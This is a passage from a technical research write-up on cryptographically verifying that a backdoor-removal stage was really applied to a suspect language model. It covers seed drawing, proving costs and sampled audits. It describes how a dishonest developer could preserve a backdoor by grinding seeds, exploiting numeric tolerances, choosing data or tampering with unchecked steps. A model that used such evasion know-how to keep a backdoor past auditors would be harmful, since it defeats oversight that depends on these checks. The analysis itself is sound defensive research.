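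Shamsabadi and colleagues considered letting the auditor choose the seed alone, but saw two problems. An auditor who knew the noise could infer information about the private data, and a dishonest auditor could bias the training and blame the company. The first problem matters less for a removal stage, which usually has no privacy guarantee, so the seed can be public as long as nobody could predict it. The second problem remains, because an auditor who colludes with the developer could supply a seed the developer has already tested.

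The joint draw takes only a short exchange of messages. However, the training that Shamsabadi and colleagues proved was much simpler than a removal stage for a language model. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on features from a fixed extractor. The 225 updates took about 100 hours and reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A fair seed also doesn't stop the company from choosing the data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider who controls the training data can pass several kinds of cryptographic audit with a model that lacks the certified property. They count *Confidential-DPproof* among the vulnerable systems because the company still chooses what to train on. As one remedy, they suggest that each person sign their own record, but they leave an efficient version to future work. For a removal stage,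 an auditor could more simply choose the data, as with the prompts for distillation, or at least choose the collection the data come from.

### Counting restarts and abandoned runs

Even with a fair draw, a developer can look at the result, abandon the run and start over. After k draws, the chance that at least one leaves the backdoor working is again 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is almost 3% after three draws and 95% after 300. The verifier therefore needs to know how many draws took place, including those that led to no published model.

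A hardware failure does not justify a new draw, because the developer can restart with the same commitments and seed. A run that damages the model too much is harder to deal with. P could specify in advance that the developer tests the result and, if the score is below a stated threshold, derives a second seed from the first. The proof would then have to show that the first run failed. Retrying still favours the backdoor somewhat if the seeds that do the least damage to the model's abilities also do the least damage to the backdoor, so P should allow only a few attempts.

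Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, call repeated trials "seed grinding" and try to prevent it without an auditor. The trainer picks k, commits to it and computes:

r = k ⊕ H(commitment to k ‖ context)

The context includes an identifier for the training run, the step, the batch and the commitment to the data. Once the trainer publishes the commitment to k, the seed for each step follows from it. But the trainer can compute the hash alone, so it can try any number of values of k before publishing one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that each candidate would need its own full proof. This seems too optimistic, because a dishonest trainer can run the candidates without proofs and prove only the one it keeps.

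They acknowledge that some risk remains in practice, and recommend logging the first commitment publicly before training, adding outside randomness from a source such as a beacon or the hash of a new blockchain block, and allowing only one proof per training identifier. The outside randomness and the log seem indispensable for a removal stage, because the prover may be the attacker.

The limit of one proof per identifier works only if somebody other than the developer issues the identifiers. Otherwise a developer could register 300 nearly identical models, wait for the draw and publish the one whose backdoor survived. Nobody could detect this from the log, because commitments hide how similar the models are. Admitting only identified companies to the log would make this harder, though an attacker might still register through several companies.

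### Checking which examples went into each batch

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a sampler with two modes. In the public mode, the trainer publishes a seed together with the commitment to the data. A verifier can use the seed and the step number to work out which examples belong in each batch, and check that they come from the committed dataset. In the private mode, the trainer keeps the batches hidden but proves that every example belongs to the dataset and that no category, such as medical texts, exceeds its quota.

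Both modes stop a trainer from slipping in outside examples, but neither shows that the seed was drawn fairly. In the public mode, a verifier can confirm that the trainer used the published seed, but not that it was the first seed the trainer tried. In the private mode, the order comes from a hidden number that the trainer supplies for each run, and the quotas allow many orders.

The sampler could still be used in a commit-then-draw protocol. The trainer already declares a seed policy as part of the training program, and can have a third party record the commitments before training starts. The policy would have to require that the seed come from randomness drawn after the third party has recorded the commitments. The same seed would also have to control masks, noise and starting weights, which a batch sampler does not cover.

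### Does a late draw stop an adaptive attacker?

For a given suspect model θ, let q(θ) be the probability over random seeds that its backdoor survives the stage:

q(θ) = Pr_r[the backdoor survives P(θ, D, r)]

If the prover chooses the seed, it may need only one seed that lets the backdoor survive. If the seed is drawn only once, after the commitment, the backdoor survives with probability q(θ), whatever the prover does afterwards. Luck and colleagues prove a similar result for test data drawn after the commitment. They show that a model that clearly lacks the required property passes only if the random sample is misleading.

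An adaptive attacker still chooses θ, and can aim for a model with a high q(θ). If the backdoor survives almost every seed, drawing the seed fairly makes little difference. The strengthened backdoor of Zhan and colleagues suggests that an attacker can achieve this at least against ordinary training, since in one model it largely survived although nobody chose the seed to favour it.

The verifier can make the attacker's task harder by having the procedure itself chosen at random. The developer would publish a list of procedures beforehand, and R would determine which one to run. The table gives made-up probabilities that each of three backdoors survives each of two procedures.

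| Backdoor | Procedure 1 | Procedure 2 | Even draw between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to survive procedure 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Built to survive procedure 2 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Built to survive both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the stage always uses procedure 1, the attacker picks the first backdoor and succeeds 90% of the time. With an even draw, the third backdoor becomes the best choice, and the success rate falls to 70%. The late draw therefore helps only to the extent that surviving several procedures is harder than surviving one. If the third backdoor survived each procedure 95% of the time, the attacker would use it in either case, and the draw would not lower the success rate. Experiments on removal have tested fixed procedures, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

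Choosing the strength of a treatment at random, such as the amount of noise, probably adds little, because a backdoor built to survive the strongest setting will often survive the weaker ones. Always using the strongest setting that the model can tolerate would be simpler. Choosing at random which layers or weights to disturb seems more useful, since an attacker who doesn't know the location has to protect the backdoor everywhere. Adding a weak procedure to the list of options can make the stage less effective, because the draw will sometimes select it.

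Drawing the data late has a more predictable benefit. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents in a public collection of 100 million, and the stage draws 100,000 documents at random after the commitment. The sample will contain 0.25 poisoned documents on average. In the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To expect that many in the sample, the attacker would have to plant 250,000 in the collection. Restoring a backdoor that is already in the model may take far fewer. Fu and Gao needed only five poisoned examples, and an attacker could expect five in the sample after planting 5,000.

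Drawing the data late also prevents an attacker who is also the prover from choosing clean examples that preserve the backdoor, such as inputs that make the backdoor's neurons look active before fine-pruning. It does little against a backdoor that survives training on any ordinary data.

### Why the same seed can give different weights

A fixed seed determines every random choice, but two honest runs on graphics processors (GPUs) may still end with slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs compute parts of a long sum in parallel, and the order in which they add the partial results can change from run to run. Later training updates can amplify these differences.

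Repeating a run with the same seed can produce slightly different weights. An auditor who checks a run by repeating it may therefore get weights that don't match the developer's commitment, even though both followed the procedure. The auditor has to accept small differences, as Seddik and colleagues do in their protocol. This variation also weakens the rule that a restart with the same seed is harmless, because a developer can repeat the run many times and keep the result they prefer.

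Developers can reduce the variation with software settings that force a fixed order of operations, though these usually slow the computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports using such settings and documenting the remaining variation, such as small differences in how the GPU schedules its work.

Zero-knowledge proofs mostly avoid the rounding problem by representing numbers as integers, whose sums are the same in any order. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore separate the training arithmetic from the proof arithmetic and include the numerical precision in the public statement. If the developer releases exactly the weights that the proof arithmetic produces, the seed and the other inputs fully determine those weights.

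Some systems instead accept any result within a tolerance of the exact one, which gives the prover a new choice at every step. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the tolerance for each coordinate of an update is the sum of two error allowances, one of which is 0.003 by default. If this applies to the weights directly, as the formula suggests, a prover could shift each trained weight by up to 0.003 per step. A typical update with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0001 moves a weight by about 0.0001. A prover could therefore use the tolerance to push the weights back towards the backdoor, even if the seed was drawn fairly. To prevent this, a removal stage should require exact agreement with the proof's arithmetic, or at least set a tolerance far smaller than a normal update.

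## What would it cost to prove each stage?

Drawing a seed fairly takes only a log entry and a few messages. Proving what the stage does with the seed takes far more computation, and the amount varies greatly between procedures. The published figures cover only single training steps and forward passes, so the computation needed to prove a whole removal stage has to be estimated from them.

### Why a proof costs more than the computation

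A verifier can check a matrix product with much less work than computing it. Let C be the claimed product of the matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks that:

A(Br) = Cr

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), A(Br) and Cr both equal (63, 143). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145). For matrices with n rows and n columns, ordinary multiplication takes n³ steps and the check takes about 3n², or roughly 1,400 times fewer at n = 4,096. *VeriLoRA* uses a related method that also works on matrices the verifier cannot see.

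Most of the prover's computation goes to table lookups, arithmetic on large numbers, and committing to the model's weights. Functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, don't reduce to sums and products, so the prover has to show that each input and output appears in a public table. *VeriLoRA* splits every softmax input into five pieces and looks each one up in a table of 65,536 entries. It also represents every number as an element of a finite field of about 254 bits, whereas ordinary training often uses 16 bits per number.

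### Measured proving times

| Source | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image network, 10 million parameters | One training iteration on 16 images | 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | Llama, 3 billion | One low-rank training step on one text sample | 122 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | OPT, 13 billion | One low-rank training step on one text sample | 249 seconds |
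| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | Main operations of a forward pass on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | Main operations of a forward pass on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

Abbaszadeh and colleagues report 15 minutes in one version of their abstract and 22 in another. Their network is over a thousand times smaller than the largest language models in the table, but their proof covers updates to all the network's weights. *VeriLoRA* proves updates only to small matrices added to one part of each attention layer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point for proofs of training, because the large base model stays fixed.

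The *VeriLoRA* times are for a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The forward and backward passes each take about half of the total, and the update takes less than a second. For the model with a total of 249 seconds, the forward pass therefore takes about 125 seconds, close to the 131 seconds that Liang and colleagues report for a forward pass at the same model size.

*VeriLoRA* puts the slowdown from proving at about three orders of magnitude, but its figures for the 3-billion-parameter model suggest a factor of 137, since a step takes 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 seconds with one. This factor excludes the time to commit to the weights, which was 156 seconds for this model and 554 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter one. With low-rank training, the developer can commit to the frozen base once and reuse the commitment at every step.

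Checking the proof takes 1.87 seconds for the smaller model, which is longer than the training step itself, so a verifier who received 1,024 such proofs would save no time by checking them instead of repeating the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a prover can fold the proofs of many steps into one certificate for the whole run. Abbaszadeh and colleagues do this, and their verifier needs about a tenth of a second however many iterations the run had, though the prover still has to prove every step.

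### What each procedure has to prove

| Stage | Operations outside training | Training the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | A weighted sum of committed weights | None, if the models are compatible |
| Partial reinitialization | Random generator, mask, weighted sum of weights and noise | Recovery training, with a teacher pass if the model learns by imitation |
| Fine-pruning | Forward passes on clean data, averages, ranking, mask | Fine-tuning of the pruned model |
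| Supervised safety fine-tuning | None | Forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update at each step |
| Latent adversarial training | None | The same, plus a forward and a backward pass for each step of the inner attack |
| Distillation into a fresh network | Random generator for the starting weights | A teacher pass on all the data and the student's entire training |

Merging takes little computation to prove because a random check works for sums too. Suppose a developer averages the weights θ = (4, 10) and φ = (6, 2) and releases θ' = (5, 6). The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (3, 7), multiplies each vector's entries by the matching entries of r and adds the products. This gives 82 for θ, 32 for φ and 114 for twice θ', which matches because 82 + 32 = 114. If the developer had released (5, 7), the last figure would be 128 and the check would fail.

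Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) use checks of this kind for another purpose in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, and prove that a wrong result passes with probability 1/q, where q is the size of the field. Committing to three sets of 13 billion weights would take about 28 minutes at *VeriLoRA*'s slowest rate, and the check itself should add little time. The partner's proof of origin takes the most computation of any part of a merge, and the developer needs it before the merge begins.

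The choice of random generator has a surprisingly large effect on the work needed to prove a partial reset. In *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate that a GPU can prove about a million constraints per second, where a constraint is one elementary equation that the computation must satisfy. They estimate that one call of SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes about 7,500 constraints, while one call of a hash designed for proofs takes about 75.

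Suppose the mask and noise need four random bytes per weight, and each hash call yields 32 bytes. Proving the random numbers for 13 billion weights would then take about 3,400 GPU-hours with SHA-256 and 34 with the other hash. If the seed is public, the verifier can generate the mask and noise directly, so the proof doesn't need to include this step.

Proving the ranking in fine-pruning takes little compute, because the prover doesn't need to prove a full sort, only that every deleted neuron had an average activity at or below some threshold and every remaining neuron had one at or above it. Proving the averages takes more. For a model with 13 billion parameters, each forward pass takes 131 seconds to prove, so 1,000 clean inputs take 36 GPU-hours. In the original procedure, the developer also measures accuracy repeatedly while deleting neurons, and proving ten such measurements on 1,000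 inputs would add another 364 GPU-hours. The developer could avoid this by fixing the share of neurons to delete in advance, but might then delete too many or too few.

When a model is distilled on text sampled from a teacher, the proof must also cover the teacher's generation of that text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once, so the prover no longer has to prove the growing text again for every new token. A developer could skip proving the generation and commit to the text as ordinary data, but then a dishonest developer could insert any text and attribute it to the teacher.

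### An estimate for 13 billion parameters

In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, latent adversarial training took 1,024 steps. At 250 seconds per step, proving 1,024 steps of low-rank fine-tuning on a single A100 takes:

1,024 × 250 s = 256,000 s ≈ 71 hours

If the inner attack also takes eight steps, each with its own forward and backward pass, the prover has to prove nine pairs of passes instead of one. Proving time rises from 71 hours to 640 hours, or about 27 days.

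The same arithmetic gives rough figures for the other stages. The table assumes one sequence of 512 tokens per step, 250 seconds to prove a training step and 131 seconds to prove a teacher pass. The prices are based on $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

| Stage | What the prover has to prove | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,024 steps | 71 | $140 |
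| Fine-pruning | 1,000 forward passes and 1,024 steps | 108 | $220 |
| Distillation into a pre-trained student | 3,000 sequences | 318 | $640 |
| Latent adversarial training | 1,024 steps with eight attack steps each | 640 | $1,300 |
| Partial reset with a short recovery | 39 million tokens | 8,100 | $16,000 |
| Distillation into a fresh network | 260 billion tokens | 54 million | $107 million |

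The recovery in the fifth row uses 0.015% of a 260-billion-token corpus, the same share that Lee and colleagues used in their short recovery on Gemma. Their strongest setting needed 60–80% of the compute of retraining, and a proof at that setting would cost tens of millions of dollars. The last row uses the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model.

The prices look surprisingly low for the short stages. The waiting time need not be a problem either. The developer can run the whole stage first and commit to the weights after every step, and then have different GPUs prove different steps at the same time. With 64 GPUs, the 27 days would shrink to ten hours. But the figures are only indicative, for several reasons:

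- *VeriLoRA* trains only added matrices, while most of the removal experiments changed all the weights. The developer would then need a new commitment to the whole model after each step. At 554 seconds, that alone would more than triple the cost of a step.
- Each step in *VeriLoRA* covers one text sample. Sheshadri and colleagues used batches of 16. If the cost grows in proportion, latent adversarial training takes about 10,000 GPU-hours.
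- Their loss compares two answers under two models, so each update requires more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.
- The proof of the update in *VeriLoRA* covers only sums and products. Adam, the most common optimizer, also needs square roots and divisions.
- A factor of nine may be too high for the inner attack. A perturbation in the middle of the network affects only the layers above it, so the prover could reuse the proof for the layers below.
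- These systems prove integer arithmetic. Whether a removal stage works equally well at that precision is an open question.
- The measurements come from the system's own developers and cover single steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of how to audit outsourced fine-tuning, marks them as self-reported.

Together, these corrections could raise the price of a short stage by a factor of 50 or more. For latent adversarial training, the price would still be under $100,000, which a large AI company could easily pay. Distillation into a fresh language model would remain too expensive.

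### Proving only a sample of the work

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that avoids proving every step. They intend it for pre-training runs of hundreds of billions of parameters, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a complete description of one training step.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. A device under the auditor's control hashes the traffic between the machines.
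3. Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks steps at random, and random entries within their intermediate results.
4. The developer repeats those steps from stored weights and proves that each chosen entry follows from the committed inputs.

The proof covers the arithmetic the GPUs performed, including its rounding. The developer can therefore release the trained weights themselves rather than an integer copy, and there is no error tolerance for a dishonest prover to exploit. However, the shortcut for matrix products no longer works. Computing A(Br) and Cr adds terms in different orders, so rounding can make the results differ even when the developer is honest. The prover has to recompute each sampled entry in full.

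Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of this comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. In their test on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, the fixed order slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million training run.

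Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They describe a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in native arithmetic, even for a million-parameter model, as the riskiest step.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because the model trains on its own answers. A proof would have to show that the committed model produced each answer from a committed seed, and that the developer scored it by the stated rule. Safety fine-tuning usually includes reinforcement learning, which may well be harder to prove than most removal stages, although the supervised part is easier.

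The design might not be cheaper for a short stage. Its overhead is low on a very long run because the prover proves only a small part of the run. Proving one full step at 405 billion parameters would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. If that GPU time fell in proportion to model size, proving 50 full steps at 13 billion parameters would take about 11,500 GPU-hours, compared with the estimate above of 71 GPU-hours for all 1,024 low-rank steps in integer arithmetic. Auditors could instead check single operations, at about $12 each in the 405-billion-parameter model, but each check would cover much less.

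### What a sample misses

Suppose a stage has T steps, the prover altered j of them, and the auditor checks m steps at random and would notice any alteration in those. The chance of catching the prover is:

1 − C(T − j, m) / C(T, m)

If an auditor checks 50 of 1,024 steps at random, the chance of catching a single altered step is 50/1,024, or 4.9%. If ten steps were altered, the chance of catching at least one is about 40%. To catch a single altered step with 95% probability, the auditor would have to check 973 steps, which saves almost nothing over proving all 1,024.

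Tampering with one step can be enough to defeat a removal stage. The prover could run the stage honestly and then put the original weights back at the end. Always checking the last step would prevent this, but an attacker can also tamper with an earlier step. In Fu and Gao's experiments, five poisoned examples revived backdoors, and that many would fit easily into one batch.

Sampling within a step has the same weakness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend checking 4,605 entries per result. If 1% of the entries deviate, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. But if an attacker restored just 50 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a sample of 4,605 entries from that matrix would have only about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their security argument is weaker for deviations below 1%. Observing network traffic provides a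 second check, but a short stage on a small model may run on a single machine, with no traffic between machines to observe.

The design works much better for its original purpose, which is to catch companies that hide how much they trained. Such a company has to cheat on a large share of the steps. If it used twice the data it declared, about half of the steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks would expose it with 99% probability. A backdoor requires a much smaller deviation, so a removal stage needs a proof of every step.

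### Letting an auditor repeat the stage

The need to keep the weights and data private accounts for much of the computation. Without a proof, a low-rank step takes 1.25 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, so 1,024 steps take about 21 minutes. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights and data can repeat the stage in that time and compare the results.

Seddik and colleagues reduce the computation further by having the auditor recompute only the last layers, which takes about 30% as much computation as training. The auditor first repeats some training runs to measure how much honest results differ, then uses that to set the limit for rejection. They tested this on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. But an auditor who compares only the last layers would miss a direct change to an earlier layer, so repeating every step in full seems better for a removal stage.

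A zero-knowledge proof is worth the computation it takes if the developer won't show the weights or data to anyone, or if the people who rely on the result have no auditor they all trust. If the suspect and cleaned models are both open-weight and the developer can publish the data and seed, anyone with suitable hardware can check the stage by repeating it, though they would have to account for small rounding differences between GPU runs.

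### Proofs that the weights changed only a little

Shang and colleagues avoid the cost of training proofs in a different way. They prove nothing about how a developer obtained the new weights, only that the change belongs to a permitted class. With Δ = θ' − θ for one weight matrix, the classes are:

- Small changes: the length ‖Δ‖ is at most ε.
- Low-rank changes: Δ is a sum of at most r simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row.
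- Sparse changes: at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

The prover needed 19 seconds for a small change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 29 seconds for a low-rank change and 49 seconds for a sparse one. Certifying a complete fine-tuned GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 6.2 minutes on one processor core. The proof was 1.7 megabytes and took about a hundredth of a second to check. These times don't depend on the length of the training. The prototype only simulates some of its commitments, so a finished system could be slower.

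The proof for small changes may be less strict than its reported tests suggest. The verifier multiplies the change by 40 random vectors of +1 and −1 and accepts if every result stays below a threshold. With Shang and colleagues' error setting, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4ε. By a rough calculation, a change of length 1.5ε spread over many weights would exceed that threshold, and so be rejected, in only about 13% of proofs. They report rejecting 498 of 500 such changes, so their tests may have used a stricter threshold. The other two proofs don't rely on this threshold.

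A bigger problem for a removal stage is that Shang and colleagues assume the base model is trusted and the fine-tuner is not. When the model itself is suspect, any backdoor would be in the base, so a developer who changes nothing satisfies every one of these limits and leaves the backdoor in place. Effective removal may also require changes that no tight limit would allow. Pang and colleagues reset about a fifth of all weights, and Lee and colleagues altered every weight.

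Shang and colleagues also prove that, unless the change has some structure, the proof must grow in proportion to the number of weights. This result covers only proofs without commitments or computational assumptions, so it doesn't rule out short execution proofs.

Limits on how far each step can move the weights could still supplement sampling. If the prover showed that no step moved the weights further than an honest update would, the prover could no longer restore the original weights in a single unchecked step. At 19 seconds per matrix, proving this for a model with 13 billion parameters would take about four hours per step on one processor core, or some 4,200 core-hours for 1,024 steps. But Min and colleagues found that moving the weights only part of the way back can revive a backdoor, and an attacker could spread that movement over many small steps, so the limit would have to be very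 tight.
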